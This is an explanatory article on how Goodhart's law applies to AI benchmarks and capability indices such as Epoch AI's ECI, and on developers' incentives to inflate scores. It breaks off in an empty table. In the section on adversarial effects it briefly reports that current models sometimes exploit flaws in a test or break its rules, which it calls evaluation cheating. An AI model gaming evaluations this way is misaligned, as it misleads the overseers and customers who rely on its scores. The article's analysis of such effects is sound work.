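# Goodhart effects on AI capability indices: whether public measures of AI ability are being gamed

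## Goodhart's law and what it means for an AI test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. An imaginary benchmark might have 500 mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer. A model that gets 410 of them right scores 82 per cent, and a rival that gets 390 right scores 78 per cent. The score matters because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what researchers want to know, which is how good the model is at mathematics in general.

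One benchmark covers one kind of work, so a model may lead on a programming test but trail on a test of scientific knowledge. For readers who want an overall verdict, a capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number for its general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes, is a public example. An index is a proxy built from other proxies, so problems with the component scores can affect the combined number.

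Developers, or the models themselves, may now be pursuing these scores in ways that break the link between scores and ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmarks degrade quickly, and that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning they can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. (Language models drafted most of that text, and researchers at the policy institute RAND directed and checked it.) It also attributes the degradation to optimisation pressure and to contamination, which means test questions or answers in a model's training data. Saturation differs from those two causes because models can outgrow a test's hardest questions through honest progress alone.

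### From monetary targets to test scores

The standard warning about using measures as targets comes from central banking. The British economist Charles Goodhart first presented *Problems of Monetary Management* in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published it the next year. The paper (Goodhart, 1984) calls Britain's experience after the monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". The Reserve Bank lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

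The regularity linked the quantity of money to national income. Goodhart later explained the background in a short retrospective, *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation and targeted a measure of the money supply as a manageable step towards it. Each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked incomes most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had failed, and the failures looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart says the law began as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

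Some of that failure would probably have happened even if nobody had reacted to the targets. A bank that picks the measure that fitted best in the past is partly picking the luckiest one, so the fit is likely to weaken afterwards. The rest of the failure presumably came from people changing their behaviour. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports that Andersen (1985) compared a range of developed economies and found that, in each country, the measure the authorities targeted related to the economy differently from the measures they left alone. This suggests that people reacted to the targets, but the banks had not chosen their targets at random, so the comparison cannot fully separate bad luck from reaction. Goodhart's retrospective adds that an authority that has set a target likes to show success, and may hold back when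 it notices manipulation.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was that the more everyone expects an upper second in their degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another. Her wording is a bit too strong, because a measure used as a target can get slightly worse or much worse, and for AI tests the main question is how much worse.

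According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, noticed the problem independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. He pointed to Chicago, where people distrusted the voting statistics despite their elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Jobs and money depended on the votes, whereas very little had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote. If AI tests work the same way, the benchmarks to worry about are the ones with the highest stakes, however carefully their makers guard them.

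### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. For an AI test, a weaker relationship is enough to cause problems, but the paper's four categories (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) still apply well.

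Regressional effects can occur without any bad behaviour. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty versions of a model, runs each on the 500 problems and releases the top scorer. That version is probably good, but it probably also had some luck with which problems came up, because choosing the highest score selects for both skill and luck. Its score will tend to drop on a new set of problems. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental kind of Goodhart effect because it affects every inexact measure.

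An extremal effect appears when scores move outside the range where anyone has checked the proxy. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. A benchmark can have a similar limit. Suppose the answer key for a 500-problem mathematics benchmark has 15 errors. Between 40 and 80 per cent, a higher score means better mathematics. But a model with perfect mathematics would score 97 per cent, and could reach 99 only by reproducing some of the errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal effects to extrapolation, and treats them as harder to anticipate than regressional effects because the change is sharp.

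Causal Goodhart effects arise when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising models against an automated grader, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so the grader may come to score longer answers higher, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. On a multiple-choice benchmark with no penalty for errors, a developer could get a similar effect by training a model never to leave a blank. With four options, guessing earns about a quarter of the marks on questions the model cannot answer, though the training adds no knowledge. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classroom example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skill can raise marks on two different tests at once. This should worry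 anyone who builds an index, because from outside it looks a lot like a broad gain in ability.

The adversarial kind involves a second party with its own aims. A developer that knows which benchmarks customers read can add questions from those benchmarks to its training data. Manheim and Garrabrant compare some of these cases to the (perhaps legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The second party can also be the model being tested. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to act this way, but warned that later ones might. Current models sometimes do, exploiting flaws in a test or breaking its rules instead of solving the task as intended, a practice known as evaluation cheating.

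### How much to discount a high score

Ordinary error has a remedy, at least on paper. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes", meaning the rule for revising an estimate in the light of evidence. Let M be a model's score, G its ability and e the error, and count each from the average, so that

M = G + e.

Suppose that G and e are independent and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. Then the expected ability of a model with score m is

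E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in ability. It is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of ability from score, and with normal distributions the straight line is exact.

If the variance of ability is 4 and the variance of error is 1, ability accounts for 4/5 of the variance in scores. A model that scores 10 points above average then has an expected ability 8 points above average, and the other 2 points are expected to be luck. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.9. A rival that scores 9 points above average has an expected ability 7.2 above average, and the chance that the leader is better is about 74 per cent. The order of the scores is therefore still the best guess at the order of ability, but the expected gaps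 in ability are smaller than the gaps in scores.

One critic argues in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that this is not Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect before anyone selected on it and gets no worse at the top. The formula supports this, since the slope is 0.8 at every score. The critic concedes that correlation falls within a narrow band of top scorers, but it falls within any narrow band. On the narrower question of whether anyone is gaming AI tests, the objection seems right. A laboratory that releases its luckiest version publishes a score that is too high, and a reader who knows the two variances can correct it.

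### When someone raises the error on purpose

The correction assumes that errors average zero, have a known spread and are unrelated to ability. Deliberate gaming can make all three assumptions false.

Suppose the variances stay the same, but developers learn to add points to their scores without improving their models. The number of added points varies across developers, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and for now is unrelated to ability. A score 10 above the old average then implies an expected ability of (10 − 3) × 4 / (4 + 1 + 4), or about 3.1. A reader who still uses the old formula will estimate 8. That reader could in principle correct the formula, but only with independent evidence of ability, because no one can tell from the scores alone how much of a general rise came from the added points.

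Independence is likely to fail too, because developers with weaker models are further behind and may do more to raise their scores. In the limiting case, every developer raises its model's score to 10 and then stops. The score then carries no information about ability, so the best estimate of any model's ability is the average ability across all models.

The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same model, in which the score is the goal plus independent error, and examines how the correlation between score and goal changes among higher and higher scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. If they follow a power law, huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. When that power law also has a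 thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the correlation among top scorers turns negative, so a higher score tends to mean lower ability.

They turn this into a rough limit on how selective to be. If score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting any group smaller than the top 49 per cent may do harm, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The worked example above has a correlation of 0.89, which is harmless if the errors are normally distributed but would be a serious problem if they were heavy-tailed. This limit matters for capability rankings because people mostly read them for the top handful of models.

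This mathematical result doesn't establish what the errors on real benchmarks look like. But a leaked answer key would tend to produce a heavy tail, since most models gain nothing from it and one or two gain thirty points. We also shouldn't expect advance notice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, though it discusses training objectives rather than tests.

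### Three grades of pressure

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also criticises "adversarial" as too broad a category. This is a problem for AI tests, because ways of chasing a score range from something close to fraud to something close to ordinary engineering. Campbell described a school case that covers most of the range. An experimental programme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test marks rose, and the contractors were found to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. Most people found this scandalous, but people still debated whether contractors might tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. Ordinary good teaching also raises marks, and nobody objects to that.

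The AI counterpart of ordinary good teaching is general improvement. A developer finds better data or trains a larger model, the model gets better at most things, and its benchmark score goes up. In the notation above, G rises and the proxy rises with it, as intended.

Tutoring on similar items corresponds to targeted effort. The developer sees that a benchmark consists of competition problems with numerical answers and trains the model on thousands more of them. This is training on the test task, in which the training material resembles the benchmark's items but does not include them. The model does get better at something, but it is unclear how far the gain extends beyond problems of that form.

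Teaching the answers corresponds to score-only effort, which raises e without changing G. Contamination, evaluation cheating and selective reporting can all have this effect. In selective reporting, a developer publishes only the models, settings or benchmarks that give favourable results.

Adversarial optimisation pressure is effort by someone who knows the measure and seeks a better score whether or not the measured ability improves. Deliberate score-only effort always qualifies. Targeted effort qualifies if the developer does not care whether the skill carries over. An outsider usually cannot tell whether the developer cares, but can see how the model performs outside the test.

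| What to look at | General improvement | Targeted effort | Score-only effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Gain holds | Gain holds | Gain mostly disappears |
| Same ability, different form of task | Gain holds | Gain shrinks | Little or no gain |
| Tests of other abilities | Most rise too | Little change | Little change |
| Record of the model's work | Solves the task | Solves the task, often by a practised method | May show a recalled answer or an exploited flaw |
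| Repeat run by an outsider, all results published | Score holds | Score holds | Falls if the developer had picked the best results |

Suppose an older model scores 60 per cent on the 500 problems, on a fresh set of the same kind, and on a set that tests the same mathematics by asking for the error in a faulty proof. Its successor scores 82, 78 and 70 per cent, respectively. Of the 22-point rise on the original benchmark, about 10 points carry over to the unfamiliar format and look like general improvement in mathematics. Another 8 carry over to the fresh set but not to the unfamiliar format, which suggests targeted effort. The remaining 4 appear only on the original questions.

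The 4-point drop does not prove misconduct. A model chosen for its high score should drop a little on new questions through regression to the mean alone. The size of that drop can be calculated from the formula, and only a larger drop is evidence of another cause. The new questions may also happen to be harder. If other models also lose 4 points when run on both sets, the questions are the likely cause.

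The 8 points are harder to judge. More data would not settle whether they are real, because that depends on what the score is meant to measure. They are real for a customer who needs competition problems solved, but they overstate the model's ability for a reader who takes the benchmark as a measure of mathematics in general or sees it as one component of a capability index.

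## How many test scores become one capability number

The simplest index, an average of each model's scores, works only if every model has been run on the same tests. Few people run 2023's models on this year's benchmarks, and this year's models would score close to 100 per cent on many of the tests from 2023. Averaging whatever scores are available would favour models that were tested on easier benchmarks.

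The ECI gets round this by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

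### The curve behind the ECI

The model has one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here m is an AI model with capability C_m, and b is a benchmark with difficulty D_b. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, much as chess players and puzzles can be. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

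The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that halfway point. If a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one of them can probably do most of them, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for distinguishing two models near 145, while WeirdML is still useful for distinguishing models further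 from that level.

The index also uses the equation in reverse, to infer capabilities from scores, which lets it compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model P has taken only the easy one and model R only the hard one, and each scored 50 per cent. Model Q has taken both, scoring 88 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. Those scores place Q about 20 points above the easy benchmark and about 10 points below the hard one. The hard benchmark must then be about 30 points harder, which makes R about 30 points more capable than P.

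The whole comparison depends on Q. If Q's score on the hard benchmark were inflated, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and R would look weaker even though its own score hadn't changed.

### Fitting the curve to real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete grid would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. From these scores the fit has to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to make this sum as small as possible:

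Σ [actual score − σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))]² + a penalty for large values.

The first part is ordinary least squares. The penalty, called L² regularisation, discourages extreme estimates where there is little data. The calculation usually takes a few seconds.

Because of the S-curve, a benchmark mostly affects the capability estimates of models that score in the middle of its range. With a slope of 0.1, one extra point of capability should raise a score of 50 per cent by about 2.5 percentage points, but a score of 98 per cent by only 0.2. Saturated benchmarks therefore have little effect on the order of the top models. Very hard new benchmarks have the opposite problem, since nearly every model scores close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these new benchmarks are.

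The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public ECI instead sets its scale by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

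Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because models with more scores do more to link the benchmarks to one another, as Q did above. Epoch AI's current rule is stricter, requiring at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent after some adjustments to the raw results. Even so, a single unusual score can have a large effect on the capability number of a model that only just qualifies.

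Epoch AI has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which estimates the range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have produced the scores. Barry (2026) announced the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* and cited better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for it. Each model's ECI is now the average of its plausible values, with a 90 per cent interval around it. In Epoch AI's data on the leading models, o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6 and an interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

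The new fit assumes less noise in scores near 0 or 100 per cent. It also can't handle a perfect score, so it first clips 100 per cent to 99.9. Tim H (2026) criticises this clipping in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of value could matter because, under the equation, an expected score of 99 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9 per cent puts it 69 points above.

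### Where the ECI's scores come from

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sorts the benchmarks by who produced the scores.

| Source of the scores | Number of benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, Chess Puzzles |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.0, METR Time Horizons |
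| Developers' own reports | 14 | GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande |

Epoch AI accepts that developers might cherry-pick the scores they report. This should have little direct effect on today's top ranks, because nearly all of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores are old and easy by current standards, and they mainly help to place earlier models.

A model's score can depend on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 65 per cent for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55 per cent. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but the exact cause is hard to find because people who run benchmarks often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used. Epoch AI keeps the settings consistent across its own runs and, for most benchmarks, lets readers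 inspect the models' answers.

Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts some raw scores. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it counts the 25 per cent expected from guessing as zero, so a raw 70 per cent becomes 60. It also lowers the maximum score when a benchmark has known errors. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43 per cent of its Tier 1–3 problems. A perfect model could expect to score about 57 per cent, so Epoch AI treats 57 as full marks. This corrects much of the answer-key problem from the previous section, but only for errors that someone has found.

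Epoch AI also takes each model's best score on each benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think, to capture what the model can do at its best. This introduces a small regressional effect, which favours models that people have run in more settings.

### Indices with other designs

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 weights its four categories equally.

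| Category | Components and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across office software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
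| General | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, expert-level questions (10%) |

People choose these weights, whereas in the ECI a benchmark's influence depends on its estimated difficulty and slope. A model that gains 10 percentage points on FrontierCode gains 1.5 points on the Intelligence Index, whether it went from 10 to 20 per cent or from 85 to 95. This makes the index easy to understand, and it also lets anyone who wants a higher score see how much a gain on each component would add.

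AA-Briefcase scores require an extra step, because much of the grading compares two models' work on the same task. Those comparisons and the task results feed into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model rated 1,500 gets 0.5, which earns it 7.5 of the 15 points. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI because the curve it uses only works with scores between 0 and 1.

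The company revises the index often. In June 2026, version 4.1 moved it towards agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The company then brought in parts of version 5 early. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that version 4.2 had more realistic tasks and more private test sets "to prevent gaming", and that it dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. Version 4.3 then raised the weight on tests with private tasks or answers from 40 to 45 per cent, according to a company announcement archived by the newsletter The Code.

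These revisions keep the index useful for choosing between current models but make scores harder to compare over time. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63, but a 63 on version 5.0.1 would mean something different because the tests are different. Changing tests are less of a problem for the ECI because Epoch AI can add a benchmark and refit everything together, although the values of older models may then shift slightly even if nobody has retested them.

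Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, keeps Epoch AI's method but changes the data. Two reference pages, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describe it as an adaptation of Epoch AI's code that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most models come from Epoch AI's public dataset, but most benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. The internal and public scores overlap little, so there are few models like Q in the earlier example. An AECI score is therefore not directly comparable with a public ECI score.

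Internal benchmarks might help with saturation, and other developers can't easily train towards tests they haven't seen. But Anthropic builds both the models and the tests, and outsiders can't repeat the fit without the internal scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already used the AECI's trend to estimate how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

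### Why one number fits at all

For simplicity, Ho and colleagues used a single number to represent a model's abilities, though they say it is "of course not the case" that one number can capture them. They found that it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores.

One number can summarize many test scores because the scores are highly correlated. A model that beats another at science questions will usually beat it at programming too. Greg Burnham examined this in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variance. The weights Burnham lists for it are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it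 amounts to a general score.

The second component was much smaller. It had large positive weights on agentic tests, such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Burnham calls the component borderline significant because random data of the same shape might produce one about as large.

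The ECI method's prediction errors provide similar evidence. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models tended to do better. Two models with the same index value can therefore be good at different things. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1, each in one particular setting, both had an ECI of 138.6, but o3-mini scored 64 per cent on a mock competition mathematics exam and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40 per cent.

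Some of the correlation between test scores comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, among pupils aged 5 to 15, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both rise with age, but among 10-year-olds height barely predicts vocabulary. A high correlation across three years of models therefore doesn't show that one number can rank this month's top five models.

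Researchers have also disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found a single general factor.

Burnham offers two explanations for the correlation. In what he calls the "deep" world, models have an underlying general ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. For work that nobody has tested or trained for, a high index value is good evidence in the deep world that a model can do it, but in the contingent world it may only show how many kinds of task the developer has worked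 to improve.

He saw the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Other evidence points towards the deep world. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose identity Epoch AI keeps secret, even though developers seem unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also do nearly as well at large programming tasks in obscure languages as in popular ones. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and Epoch AI still lists the question as open.

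### What one point is worth

Even if models have a general ability, it has no natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. It argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on both scales.

The ECI equation bears this out. Define K = e^C and H = e^D, and the equation becomes

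score = K^α / (K^α + H^α).

This version predicts exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could show that C is a better measure of capability than K. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' C rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Measured by K, the same models improved exponentially, by about 73 per cent a year. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but the choice of scale can affect whether progress appears steady or speeds up, and how large any speed-up is.

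Epoch AI agrees that an ECI value means nothing on its own and that the scale is arbitrary. But it calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If the equation is right, this is true of test scores, because a 10-point rise always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount, about 2.7 when the slope is 0.1. It doesn't follow that each 10-point rise adds the same amount of usefulness or danger.

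Readers can still interpret a difference in scores by comparing it with the gap between two well-known models. On the paper's scale, o1-mini was about half of a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. This helps people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5, though Ho and colleagues admit that such intuitions are vague, and it's hard to say what a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do. Readers can also convert a difference into time. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 5-point lead is worth roughly four months of recent progress.

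Readers can also interpret an ECI value by looking at the test scores behind it. In Epoch AI's earlier dataset, the original GPT-4 had an ECI of about 126. It scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1 per cent on the mock competition exam. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87 per cent on that exam and 25 per cent on FrontierMath. These scores are concrete, but each covers only a single benchmark, and the index was meant to overcome that narrowness.

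Epoch AI has also related the ECI to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Hours are easier to picture than ECI points, but they aren't an even measure of difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

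## Who gains from a higher or lower score

Campbell's law predicts the most distortion where the most depends on a number, so the distortion of AI scores should depend on how people use them. Most uses reward a high score, because developers want customers and investors to believe their model is the best available. But Anthropic has also tied safety commitments to how quickly its models improve, and a high reading there brings extra obligations.

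### Customers, investors and gamblers

AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Few customers can try every model, so a good published score can get a model onto the shortlist, though it is harder to say how many sales follow. Todd considers revenue the hardest "benchmark" to game. A business that pays for a model every month should find out whether the model is useful, so an inflated score probably does more to win a first trial than to keep a customer.

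Investors care more about the rate of improvement, since they are paying for a company's future models as well as its current ones. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic came out as the company prepared for what could be the biggest stock-market listing ever. News of fast progress presumably helps to sell shares. But the timing doesn't show that anyone adjusted a score for investors, and the finding came with warnings about AI escaping human control, which wouldn't obviously help to sell shares.

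Gamblers also have a stake, because prediction markets such as Polymarket have taken bets on which company's model will lead a public leaderboard on a given date. Some bettors will want a particular model to do badly. If the leaderboard depends on public votes, a bettor could in principle vote to move it. An employee who knows that a strong model is about to come out could also profit, but that would misuse inside information without making the score less accurate. Bettors therefore have a motive to manipulate scores, but showing that any of them had done so would take voting records or similar evidence.

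### What developers choose to advertise

Launch announcements give a more direct view of commercial pressure. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks in press releases and company blogs, and left out the longer technical documents. They chose the developers partly by rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, so a high rank can evidently attract attention from researchers as well as customers.

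Developers had few benchmarks in common. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common, the competition mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in 47 per cent of the announcements, the tenth most common in about 25 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. Someone comparing two launches would often have found few shared tests.

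Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench presents itself as a test of programming, but only 54 per cent of the announcements that featured it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of this is harmless, since programming problems do require reasoning, but it lets a developer use one result to advertise whichever strength it wants.

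Known errors didn't seem to deter developers either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the benchmark's mentions came after that report.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now function less as standard measurements and more as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to present progress in a way that puts market positioning ahead of scientific comparison. The counts support the point about comparison, but the claim about motive is more of an inference, because a benchmark can appear only once for innocent reasons. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which nobody would expect to share tests with a programming model. Of the benchmarks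 in the sample, 28 per cent came out in 2025, so developers had less time to adopt them. Developers also need new tests when old ones saturate.

Even if the conclusion is right, choosing which benchmarks to advertise is different from training a model to do well on them. The study shows that developers use scores to sell their models, which gives them a reason to want higher ones, but it doesn't show how far any score exceeds the ability behind it. It does help show where to look for gaming, because the pressure is presumably greatest on the few benchmarks that many developers advertise. Other developers have little reason to target a test that one company mentions once.

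### When a lower reading is convenient

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for AI research and development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

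The threshold reflects a worry that AI systems that speed up AI research will produce better systems, which will then speed it up further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 report as calling the threshold a potential early warning, well short of evidence that the danger has arrived. Anthropic's report describes that danger as a year in which AI development advances as much as it would if computing power were multiplied by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

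A reading below the threshold gives Anthropic more time to finish the work it plans to have done by the time its models reach that level. This includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and internal testers who are better at finding ways past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in a review of the August report that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this.

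But Anthropic also has motives to show fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens that case. Fast progress also appeals to investors. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock-listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. We can't tell from motives alone which way Anthropic's figures would be biased, if they are biased at all.

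### How close Anthropic was to a factor of two

Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of the ECI, to measure the pace of progress by fitting a trend to its models' scores and checking whether the line has become steeper. Its broader judgement also draws on staff surveys and tests of research ability. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but added, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

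METR got a closer look from 12 August to 29 October, when its staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. It received no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) report the main figures.

| What the estimate is based on | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
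|---|---|
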